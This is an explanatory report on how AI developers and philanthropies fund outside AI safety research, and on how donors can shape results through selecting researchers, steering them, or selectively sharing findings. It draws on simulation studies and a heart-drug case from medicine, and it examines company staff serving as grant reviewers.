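# How Donors Influence Industry-Funded AI Safety Research

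## How AI developers pay for outside safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Developers are the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and the main ones in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They do much of this research with their own staff, but they also pay for outside research by university groups, non-profit institutes, graduate students and people working alone.

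Donors often fund research on their own products. The four companies founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first grants went to researchers developing tests of what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, and were limited to work on models that developers had already deployed. Researchers funded this way may have to give a donor's model a poor assessment, which could embarrass the donor.

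### Forms of support

The loosest arrangement is a gift, which funds a university or researcher without giving the donor contractual control over the work. A sponsored research agreement is a contract that sets deliverables, such as a dataset or report, and often gives the donor rights over results, data and publication. People use "grant" for both and for many arrangements in between.

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* were close to gifts. OpenAI announced the programme in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans. Labs, non-profits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI did not say how much of the $10 million came from Schmidt. It may have been half or more, in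 which case OpenAI itself spent $5 million or less. In return, OpenAI asked recipients for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public.

Two years later, OpenAI asked for more specific work. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for projects with clear deliverables, or with findings that could inform the company's own safety work. The programme opened on 1 December 2025, with individual awards of $5,000 to $100,000. OpenAI gave examples of what it hoped to receive, including datasets from under-represented languages and prototype conversations. OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, funded and ran the programme. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, is a separate donor. Beaty (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, that the Foundation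 had pledged $1 billion across all its causes over the following year. The safety of AI models is one of four fields in the Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, and the Foundation has put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of that work. The first grants were still to come at the time of writing.

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and a single body distributes it. How far removed donors are from choosing recipients depends on who runs the fund. The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator, managed the AI Safety Fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. This moved the fund closer to its corporate donors, although its sources of money had not changed. The first round of grants, in April 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached.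 The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists 11 organisations in the second round, which shared more than $5 million after a competition that drew over 100 proposals.

The Alignment Project is a pooled fund controlled by the British government. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the fund has now passed £27 million, with 60 awards in the first batch. Business Today (2026) dates OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution, about a fifth of the fund, to 19 February 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is the donor's own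 account, but it is supported by the fact that the expert review came before the grant. The fund has closed to applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* suggests that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, published on 11 June 2026, announced a joint call offering up to $10 million for work on the risks that arise when very many AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) interact. Google DeepMind's partners in the call were Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's research philanthropy), the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

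A fellowship pays a person for a fixed term. The Anthropic Fellows Program began in December 2024 and each fellowship lasts four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic offered its 2026 cohorts a stipend of $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for compute (processing power). The total is roughly $125,000 a fellow, more than the largest of OpenAI's mental-health grants. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. On 6 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and offers a monthly stipend, compute and desks at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Company staff mentor the fellows in both programmes.

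Developers can also give credits. API credits are prepaid use of a company's models over the internet, and compute credits are prepaid processing power. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offers up to $50,000 in compute credits for safety studies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the same month, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* combined $1 million in cash with up to $1 million in credits for 14 outside projects, though most of that work is on economic policy and only some is on safety. Unlike cash, credits tie a project to the donor's service. They also give researchers little access to the company itself. Fellows on OpenAI's safety programme, for example, get API credits but no access to internal systems.

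### One grant from call to renewal

Grants from OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) are the easiest to follow from stage to stage because the company published most of the conditions in advance. The programme opened on 8 September 2026 with $5 million for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI Group PBC again funds and runs it. A single award can reach $1 million, ten times the maximum for the mental-health grants.

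Donors decide what they will fund when they write a call for proposals. OpenAI named four priorities, ranging from emotional well-being to the design of safeguards, and added that it may prefer research involving its own chatbot, ChatGPT. Researchers with other questions could still apply, presumably with lower odds. The multi-agent call also drew on a donor's own research. *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice of the call from the Israeli university Technion, lists three papers that inspired it, the first of which is from Google DeepMind.

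A panel of OpenAI's "internal experts and advisors" then reviews the applications against ten criteria, with 13 November set as the deadline for telling the winners. One criterion is whether a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. Another is whether it can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they are favourable to AI companies. A donor can reasonably want both, but they can conflict, and OpenAI did not publish how much weight each criterion carries. Unsuccessful applicants get no updates, so a rejected team would have a hard time finding out which criterion led to its rejection.

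OpenAI reserved the right to require winners to sign a grant agreement or award letter, and anyone who wants the money must accept its terms. The call does not include those terms. Donors can use such agreements to claim rights over data or to review the manuscript before publication, but whether OpenAI does so here is unknown. Public funders also write demanding contracts. Under the cost rules that UK AISI applies to the Alignment Project, for example, a team must be able to back every staff hour it charges with a full audit trail. A demanding contract is therefore not in itself a sign of corporate control, and the clauses on results and publication matter more than the amount of paperwork.

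OpenAI requires an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate", so it may see preliminary results within five months of the award, well before any journal does. The Fast Grants allowed closer contact. Recipients could talk to OpenAI's researchers in a shared online workspace, and office hours were planned. Such advice is useful to newcomers, but it also lets a donor shape a project without any contractual right to do so.

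Every team must submit a final report to OpenAI. OpenAI strongly encourages teams to publish their results but does not require it, whereas under the earlier Fast Grants it expected results to become public. The looser rule spares researchers from having to publish weak work. It also means that a team with an awkward or dull finding could submit its report without publishing, and nobody outside would know about the finding, even though OpenAI had not suppressed it.

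The donor can last act when it decides whether to renew a grant, and by then it knows what the researcher found. The teen-development call does not offer a second grant. OpenAI wrote that the Fast Grants fellowship would initially last one year and that it hoped to continue the programme if things went well.

### Why researchers take the money, and why developers offer it

Safety experiments on large models are expensive, and some are impossible without the developer's cooperation. When OpenAI announced its contribution to the Alignment Project, it said that work requiring frontier models and a lot of compute is often hard for independent researchers to do. A fellowship that includes $15,000 a month for compute removes one of these obstacles.

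There are few other funders. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of which do advocacy and communications rather than research. The same funders also recur, with Schmidt or his philanthropy helping to pay for the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call. Philanthropic money is not always independent of the industry's fortunes either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of notes, the grantmaker Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of two of the biggest private donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, depends on AI, but he gives no figures. If he is right, researchers who take a philanthropist's grant instead of a developer's avoid the company's terms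 and staff but may still depend on a donor with a stake in AI.

The shortage is worse in some fields than in others. Psychologists and psychiatrists who study chatbots can also apply to ordinary health funders, whose grants are often larger. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. Even so, OpenAI's mental-health call drew more than 1,000 applications, with a budget that would cover 20 awards of the maximum size.

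Developers have given several reasons for paying. OpenAI said it wanted the Fast Grants to bring new people into the field, and it required no prior experience in alignment research (research on making AI systems act as intended). Its mental-health grants were meant to strengthen its own safety efforts and those of others. For the Alignment Project, it argued that outsiders should pursue ideas that fit no company's roadmap, because today's dominant methods may fail. Funding also helps Anthropic recruit, and the company reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined it full-time.

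Critics see a more self-interested motive. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), Matias and Epps, two scientists who study AI and developmental psychology, argued that the mental-health programme was a token effort to deflect criticism. OpenAI had announced it a week after its lawyers argued in court that the company was not to blame for a teenager's suicide. Matias and Epps pointed out that OpenAI's largest award was about a sixth of the median health grant given above. They also complained that the company was withholding its records of how people use ChatGPT, which researchers needed most. In their view, small studies without such data end inconclusively, and the resulting doubt suits a company that wants to avoid liability.

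The points about grant size and data are good and easy to check. The criticism of size applies much less to the later teen-development grants, because one of those can exceed the median health grant. The claim that such programmes succeed "every time" in heading off regulation is much harder to accept, since the article gives no count of cases. Matias and Epps are careful about motive, saying that the harm follows whether or not OpenAI's leaders intend it. That seems right, because a company can want both better science and better publicity from the same grant, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters.

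### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could sway a professional judgement. For a safety researcher, the judgement might be whether a model is dangerous, and the secondary interest might be a grant, the hope of another, or a job at the company that made the model. The term is not an accusation, since a researcher with a conflict may reach the same conclusion she would have reached without it.

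OpenAI's call for proposals on teen development requires every applicant to disclose financial relationships, industry funding and other possible conflicts of interest as a routine part of the application, along with a budget and CVs. Applicants who win funding then have a new financial relationship of this kind with OpenAI.

A financial conflict of interest can cause problems for researchers even when it doesn't bias their work. Matias and Epps report that, in their own projects, grieving families who blame a technology company for a death have refused to talk to scientists who take that company's money. They also predict that courts and policymakers will question those scientists' integrity.

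## Selection and steering: why funders and their researchers agree

Saying that a donor influenced a researcher is a stronger claim than saying she has a conflict of interest. A donor influences research when people do or publish different work than they would have without that donor. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the donor, so a claim about influence is only as good as the evidence about that, including where else the money might have come from. A psychologist who studies chatbots with OpenAI's money might otherwise have run much the same study on a health agency's grant, in which case OpenAI changed little. A student with no other offer might have left the subject altogether without the donor's money.

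Influence in this sense can be good, as when a donor pays for sound tests of dangerous models that nobody else would have run.

Donors and the researchers they fund often agree, but agreement alone does not show that the donors influenced the researchers. In selection, the donor picks researchers who already hold the views or study the topics it favours, without changing them. In steering, funded researchers change their topics, methods, conclusions or public statements because of the funding. The two sides may also agree because the evidence supports the same conclusion, in which case the money has not changed what anyone concludes. Real cases can combine all of these.

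### A worked example

Suppose 100 people research AI safety. Fifty think developers can find most dangerous behaviour by testing a model before release (view A), and 50 think such tests miss too much (view B). A developer that prefers view A funds 20 of the 100. A funded researcher writes three papers a year and an unfunded one writes one, so the field now produces 140 papers a year instead of 100. Every paper supports the view its author sincerely holds.

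If the developer funds ten researchers from each side, A gets 70 of the 140 papers. Researchers write more papers than before, but the papers are still evenly split.

Now suppose the developer selects, and funds 16 A researchers and four B researchers. The 16 write 48 papers and the 34 unfunded A researchers write another 34, so A gets 82 papers, or 59% of the total, without anyone changing their mind.

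Under steering, the developer funds ten researchers from each side, but six of the ten B researchers switch to A because of the money. Sixteen grantees now write 48 papers for A, and the 40 unfunded A researchers write 40 more. That makes 88 papers for A, or 63% of the total.

Finally, suppose that good evidence had convinced 80 of the 100 researchers of A before the developer arrived, and that the developer then funded 20 researchers chosen at random. On average, it would fund 16 A researchers and four B researchers. A would get 112 papers, or 80%, the same share as without any funding.

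| Case | Grantees who end up holding A | Papers for A | Researchers in the field who hold A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed funding | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 of 140 (50%) | 50 of 100 |
| Selection | 16 of 20 (80%) | 82 of 140 (59%) | 50 of 100 |
| Steering | 16 of 20 (80%) | 88 of 140 (63%) | 56 of 100 |
| Agreement on the evidence | 16 of 20 (80%) | 112 of 140 (80%) | 80 of 100 |

In the last three cases 80% of grantees agree with the developer, so a critic who knew only that figure couldn't tell whether the developer had chosen researchers who already agreed with it, changed six researchers' minds or done neither. Asking the unfunded researchers as well would help to identify the case of agreement on the evidence, because in that case 80% of them would hold A too. It would help much less in telling selection from steering. Under selection 34 of the 80 unfunded researchers (43%) would hold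 A, and under steering 40 of the 80 (50%) would, but a critic could interpret that difference only by knowing that the field was evenly split at the start.

Steering has the larger effect here because each researcher who switches moves three papers from B to A, whereas giving a grant to an A researcher instead of a B researcher moves only the two extra papers. But selection is easier, and a developer that gave all 20 grants to A researchers would raise A's share to 90 of 140 papers, or 64%, which is more than it got by persuading six researchers to switch.

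The example measures the balance of a literature by counting papers. Readers who consider the quality of papers and discount them according to their source would be less misled than one would expect from the percentages.

### How selection can mislead an honest field

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argued that something like the selection case happened in medicine and killed people. Arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) set off most heart attacks, and around 1980 many cardiologists believed that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would also prevent heart attacks. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients died, which was expensive and took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted arrhythmias instead, and could get a result in days or weeks.

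Drug companies looked for academic partners among researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate antiarrhythmic drugs. With company money, researchers who judged the drugs by counting arrhythmias published a great deal, and some went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA panels. Their measure slowly became the default, even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' odds of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

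The companies do not seem to have changed these researchers' views. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1978, before he worked with industry, as in 1986. Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Many industry-funded researchers later helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had sold out.

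It is less clear how much the companies' money affected the outcome. An account in the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests of treatments, attributes the outcome more to the theory, which seemed obviously right, and to small trials that measured the wrong thing. Some of the consensus may therefore have been ordinary agreement on a mistaken idea that would have formed without industry, though a single historical case can't settle this.

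Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer simulation in which steering is impossible. They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which researchers choose repeatedly between two options, here prescribing a drug or withholding it. The true success rate is 50% for withholding the drug and 45% for prescribing it. In each round, every researcher picks the option she currently thinks is better, tries it many times, and counts the successes. She then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

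They made three changes to Zollman's model. First, researchers differ in output, running 50 to 100 trials a round. Second, researchers differ in method. One who counts arrhythmias will record more successes for the drug than one who counts deaths, so each researcher *i* has her own apparent success rate, *p*ᵢ, which the computer draws at random from a normal distribution around the true rate. The variance of that distribution measures how much methods differ across the field. Third, researchers sometimes leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, chosen with probability equal to that person's share of total output.

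The company funds any researcher whose apparent success rate for the drug exceeds the true rate by more than a threshold *T*, and each grant adds *F* trials a round to that researcher's output. In the main runs *T* was 0.03, so the company funded anyone whose method put the drug's success rate above 48%. *F* was 20 or 100. Average output was 75 trials, so the smaller grant would increase an average researcher's output by about a quarter and the larger would more than double it.

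Even small amounts of funding made the 20 simulated researchers significantly less likely to reach the right conclusion, which was to withhold the drug, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it had nobody to prefer. When methods varied, researchers were somewhat less likely to reach the right conclusion even without a company, since a few with misleading methods could persuade the others. Funding made the problem much worse by giving those few more results to share and more students to train.

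Adding an independent public funder had a more surprising effect. When that funder supported the most productive researchers, it made the field less reliable, because company money had already raised those researchers' output. The field did significantly better when the funder ignored company-paid trials in judging applicants. A government or philanthropic fund could similarly make AI safety research less reliable if it counted papers written on a developer's grant toward an applicant's record.

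A model like this is evidence that selection can mislead a field of honest people, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. The company's preferred option is wrong by assumption. If it were right, the same funding would help researchers reach the truth faster. The simulated researchers also never discover that their methods are faulty, whereas real cardiologists eventually ran the right trial.

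Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected to another assumption, that the company knows exactly which way each researcher's method leans. No real donor knows this, and they suspected that the whole result might depend on it. In their version, the company starts without this knowledge and funds researchers by trial and error. It becomes more likely to fund a researcher again after a favourable result and less likely after an unfavourable one. It learns nothing about researchers it has not funded. Half of its choices are random, so that it doesn't commit too early to a few researchers whose first results happened to be favourable.

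They expected the bias to weaken, but over 400 rounds with 100 researchers the company could still stop the field from agreeing on the truth, and this was easier when methods varied more. Adding a funder who gave money at random partly counteracted the company. The objection was fair, but the result seems to survive it. However, the company in their model can fund as many researchers as it likes in every round, and a donor with 20 grants would learn more slowly.

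The distinction matters because the usual safeguards are aimed at steering. Holman and Bruner examined guidance that advises researchers who take industry money to secure freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers and independent oversight. They concluded that perfect compliance would do nothing about selection. The cardiologists had no misconduct to report, since each was defending a respectable position.

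### Misleading the public with honest results

A company can also mislead people without paying any researchers, by publicising only the independent studies that suit it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic, called selective sharing, alongside biased production, in which a company pays for its own studies and publishes only the helpful ones. The tobacco industry used both in its campaign against the evidence on smoking.

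Their model also starts from Zollman's. Scientists compare a familiar option, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Policymakers run no experiments and initially doubt the new option. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' genuine results but passes on only those that favour the old option.

The propagandist has plenty of misleading results to choose from because small studies often point the wrong way by chance. If the new option works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of honest studies will record success in fewer than half their patients. That share falls to about 13% with 100 patients and below 0.1% with 1,000. Under many of the settings Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

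Policymakers did better when they heard from more scientists, when the new option was much better than the old one, and when studies were larger. Adding scientists to the field generally did not help policymakers who still heard from the same number, and often made things worse, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from.

Under biased production, the company does best to split its money into the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 observations, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures. If the success rate were 55%, readers would see about 450 failures and no successes. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly show more successes than failures.

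Biased production and selective sharing fall outside selection and steering, because neither requires a funder to choose researchers for their views or to change those views. Biased production still counts as influence on research, since it alters what gets published, but it requires control over publication. Selective sharing changes only which parts of the literature people see. A developer could do this by citing only the outside studies that reflect well on its models.

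Weatherall and colleagues pointed out that selection and selective sharing also work well together. A company can fund researchers whose methods or topics suit it, which produces more favourable results for it to publicise. Those results may be sound. The tobacco industry's research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, because the industry wanted to be able to point to a cause other than smoking. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies do much the same when they support research on how users behave instead of how products work.

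The policymakers in this model take what the propagandist passes on at face value, and they may count one study twice if they hear about it from two people. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern was similar. They also left out runs in which the scientists reached the wrong answer, which were at most 10% of the data. They accept that modelling alone can't establish that the tactics worked for tobacco, and rely on historical evidence for that. Bruner helped to write both this paper and the one on heart drugs, and O'Connor helped to write the one on technology companies, so the papers belong to one line of work and do not confirm each other independently.

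### Tests that could tell them apart

The easiest test is to compare a researcher's record before and after the grant. Holman and Bruner could tell from this comparison that Morganroth had not changed his position. In the worked example, an investigator who read everyone's earlier papers would find six people who had switched sides under steering and none under selection. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so the investigator would have to compare them with similar researchers who got no money over the same years. The earlier record must also go back far enough, because someone who hopes for a grant may adjust her work well before she applies.

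A better test is to compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If reviewers rate two proposals about equally and only one is funded, later differences between the two researchers probably come from the grant. Developers' calls for proposals, such as OpenAI's on mental health, draw far more applicants than the developers can fund, so there are enough rejected applicants to make this comparison possible. But an outsider would need the reviewers' scores and the names of rejected applicants, which donors rarely release.

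This test would also underestimate steering if everyone who applied had already changed their plans to please the donor, because winners and losers would then look alike. It doesn't measure selection, because it compares applicants whom the donor rated alike. Measuring selection would require comparing the winners' earlier views with those of all the applicants, and the applicants' earlier views with those of the rest of the field.

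A third test is possible when a donor suddenly stops paying. In the worked example, everyone would go back to writing one paper a year. Under selection, A's share would fall from 59% to 50% at once. Under steering, it would fall to 56% if the six converts kept their new opinion, and to 50% only if they returned to their old one. The size of the fall under steering would help show whether the money had persuaded them or only bought their cooperation. The test requires that the donor stopped for a reason unrelated to the findings, such as a bankruptcy or a change of strategy. Winkle's cancelled contracts don't qualify, because the companies dropped him over what he had found.

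### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran a version of the near-miss test on medical research in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own topics for many of its grants, but it also issues targeted calls, each with roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as children's brain tumours or therapy for opioid abuse. Myers used these calls to measure how far funding changes what scientists study.

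Myers described the first part of the work in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an article for general readers. He compared scientists who had submitted proposals of equal quality but had different chances of winning because of NIH budget constraints unrelated to them. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. So the grants steered scientists into research they would not otherwise have done. Both effects faded after four to five years.

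In the second part, Myers asked how much money it would take to get scientists to apply for work further from their own. He measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives a high score when two documents both make frequent use of the same rare terms. He then combined these scores with the money on offer and who applied, allowing for the competition each scientist could expect. If scientists pass up a large call far from their work and apply for a smaller one close to it, their choices show how much they would need to be paid to move.

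NIH would have to offer four times the funding to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, a difference Myers calls qualitatively small. The abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates such distances with a scientist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The likely next projects ranged from a dengue vaccine, one standard deviation closer than average, through a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, to a method of tracking genetic changes in viruses, one standard deviation further away than average. For a 30% change in their work, which is common in the data, scientists would expect about $4 million, much more than NIH awards through any of its usual grants.

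The calls mostly attracted people who were already close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the subject had roughly 100 times the effect on applications that being at the 80th percentile had. The amount of money mattered far less. More productive scientists also tended to apply for the targeted grants, and Myers thought this might more than make up for the extra cost of directing research. So even when a funder tries to steer research, much of the result comes from selecting people who were already close to the subject.

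Most grants from developers are smaller than the sums in Myers's study. Even the largest of OpenAI's teen-development awards would be only a quarter of the $4 million he estimated for a 30% change. If redirecting researchers cost about as much in AI safety as in medicine, such grants would mainly go to researchers who already worked near the topic, and their agreement with the company would mostly result from selection.

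Changing topics probably costs less in AI safety, though. Medical researchers may have to replace laboratory equipment worth more than $100,000 apiece, while a researcher who tests chatbots can often turn to a new question with the same computers. NIH also uses its calls to fill gaps in subjects that scientists have tended to neglect, and scientists may ask for more money to work on those than on a fashionable topic. Myers's estimates also cover only changes of topic, not changes in what researchers conclude. A researcher can soften a criticism or leave out an awkward result without any new equipment or training, so that kind of steering may take very little money.

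### Two hard cases

Suppose an applicant plans to compare how four companies' chatbots talk to teenagers, then reads that OpenAI may prefer research involving ChatGPT and submits a proposal about ChatGPT alone. If she wins the grant and compares all four chatbots anyway, she has changed only the wording of her proposal. This is selection, because OpenAI has funded someone who already wanted to do roughly what it was looking for. If she drops the other three, the call has steered her, even though nobody at OpenAI asked her to change anything.

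An investigator could not tell from her published papers which of these had happened, and the rewritten proposal might be misleading. The investigator would need her earlier plans, perhaps a draft or an application to another funder. If her proposal is rejected, she may run the narrower study anyway because she has already designed it, and OpenAI will have influenced research it didn't pay for. Without OpenAI's call, she might have rewritten the proposal for another donor. In that case OpenAI's influence is the difference between the two rewritten versions, which might be small.

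A student who enters the field because of the money is harder to classify, because she has no earlier record in it. Suppose she would have gone into medical imaging but takes a developer's safety fellowship instead because it pays well. The funding changed her topic, so this is steering. It also takes far less money than the steering Myers measured, since she has no laboratory or established line of work to give up. It is less clear whether the money has also steered her opinions, because she may have had none about AI safety before, and what she comes to think will depend partly on who trains her.

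Holman and Bruner's newcomers are in the same position when they copy the methods of productive researchers. If ten students joined the field in the worked example and chose supervisors in proportion to the number of papers each supervisor wrote, about six would learn view A under selection, compared with five under even-handed funding. The donor would have chosen only among people who had already made up their minds, but it would still have affected what the next generation believed. To detect this effect, an investigator would have to follow the students for some years, along with applicants who narrowly missed the same fellowships.

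## Company staff as reviewers of grant proposals

When a developer funds outside research, its staff can take part at several stages, from drafting the call for proposals to reviewing submissions and approving the final list. Some of these stages give them far more power than others.

### What each role allows

Staff who write the call for proposals affect which proposals arrive, because researchers read the call before deciding what to propose. Staff can therefore keep a subject out of the programme without rejecting any proposals.

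Staff who invite applicants have even more control than staff who only review proposals. Researchers who aren't invited may never learn the money was available, so they have no decision to complain about. An invited round also leaves no rejected applicants, so no one can compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Invitations can make sense, though, because a new fund can start months sooner if it approaches a few teams it already knows are competent.

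Company staff who score grant proposals have one vote among several, while those who only advise have none. People inside a fund can confuse the two roles. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, asks a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on proposed grants. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, the organisation that runs the process at first told its own recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. The panel never had that power, and the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. Outsiders could therefore also misjudge the powers of a fund's "advisory committee" from its name.

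A veto lets one person stop a project that everyone else supports, but not push a favourite through. Even an unused veto can have an effect if reviewers drop proposals they expect the company to block. Final approval works in much the same way when the approver can only accept or refuse what the reviewers recommend. An approver who can also fund projects that the reviewers ranked low or never saw controls the whole programme.

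Developers' staff know things that few outsiders do, such as which tests their company already runs, how much computing an experiment is likely to need, and whether a proposed safeguard would make a product too slow to use. Much of this is unpublished, so a panel without company staff may fund work that a developer has already finished. Company staff could supply most of this information in writing as advisers without a vote.

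Reviewers also see applicants' ideas early. Suppose a university team proposes a new way of getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. A reviewer at the company that makes the chatbot would know about the method months before the team started work. The company could fix the weakness, which would be good for users but might leave the team with nothing to find. It could also run the experiment itself, with more staff and computing power, and publish first. If the proposal included early results on a competitor's model, the reviewer would learn something about the competitor too. A confidentiality agreement can stop reviewers from passing on documents, but they would still know what the proposal said.

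### How two reviewers out of seven can sink a proposal

Suppose a fund can pay for ten of the 100 proposals it receives. Seven reviewers, two of whom work for AI companies, score each proposal out of ten, and the fund ranks proposals by average score. One proposal would test how easily users can prompt those companies' models to break their safety rules. The five independent reviewers each give it 8, and the two company reviewers each give it 4, which lowers its average from 8 to 6.9.

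If the tenth-best proposal averages 7.5, the team's average of 6.9 is too low to get any funding, even though five of the seven reviewers thought highly of its plan and no one vetoed it. If the fund could pay for half the proposals, 6.9 would probably be enough.

| Five independent reviewers each give | Two company reviewers each give | Average | Wins a grant at a cut-off of 7.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
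| 8 | 8 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 8 | 6 | 7.4 | No |
| 8 | 4 | 6.9 | No |
| 7 | 10 | 7.9 | Yes |

Two scores of 6 from the company reviewers, which hardly anyone would call hostile, are also enough to keep the proposal from being funded. Company reviewers can get a proposal funded too, as the last row shows, by giving full marks to one that the other reviewers thought was only good.

The low scores might be justified. The company reviewers may know from colleagues who have tried the proposed test that its results are unreliable. An outsider who saw only the average score could not tell whether this knowledge or self-interest explained it, and the reviewers themselves might not be sure.

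The fund could rank proposals by the median, the middle score when the seven are sorted. The company reviewers would then make no difference in any of the four rows, but the fund would also ignore two well-informed people who had spotted a real flaw. It could instead ask company reviewers to step aside when a proposal concerns their employer's products. Recusal rules usually cover reviewers who work, or recently worked, for the applicant's organisation. They would not cover this conflict, because the reviewer has no tie to the applicant and works for the company whose model the applicant wants to test.

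The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, has its managers score applications from −5 to +5. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, it approves a grant if the average exceeds a threshold, which it expects to set between 2.5 and 3. If five managers gave a proposal 4 and two gave it 0, the average would be 2.9, so approval would depend on the exact threshold. One manager also writes an assessment that the others read before they score. That manager probably influences the result beyond their own score, since the others will have the assessment in mind when they decide.

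### The AI Safety Fund

When the four companies announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023, they made the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, the intermediary between themselves and the applicants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, an advisory committee would support Meridian and would include independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and "experts from AI companies". Meridian wrote in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would work with the Forum to draw on the member companies' expertise. Neither organisation said how many company experts would sit on the committee, or whether they would score proposals.

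The first grants, in April 2024, went only to researchers the fund had approached, and the Frontier Model Forum did not explain who had drawn up the list. By then, the duties of advisory committee members included giving guidance on further ways to share the funded work.

Some of these early grants seem to have led to later ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes two sets of test questions that the fund had paid for. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 322 questions to test whether AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights, a company, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Both won money again in the open competition that followed, where a team's track record in AI safety was one of the criteria. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public funder did harm by rewarding company-funded output in this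 way. But two winners out of 11 are weak evidence of a similar problem here, and they may have had the best proposals.

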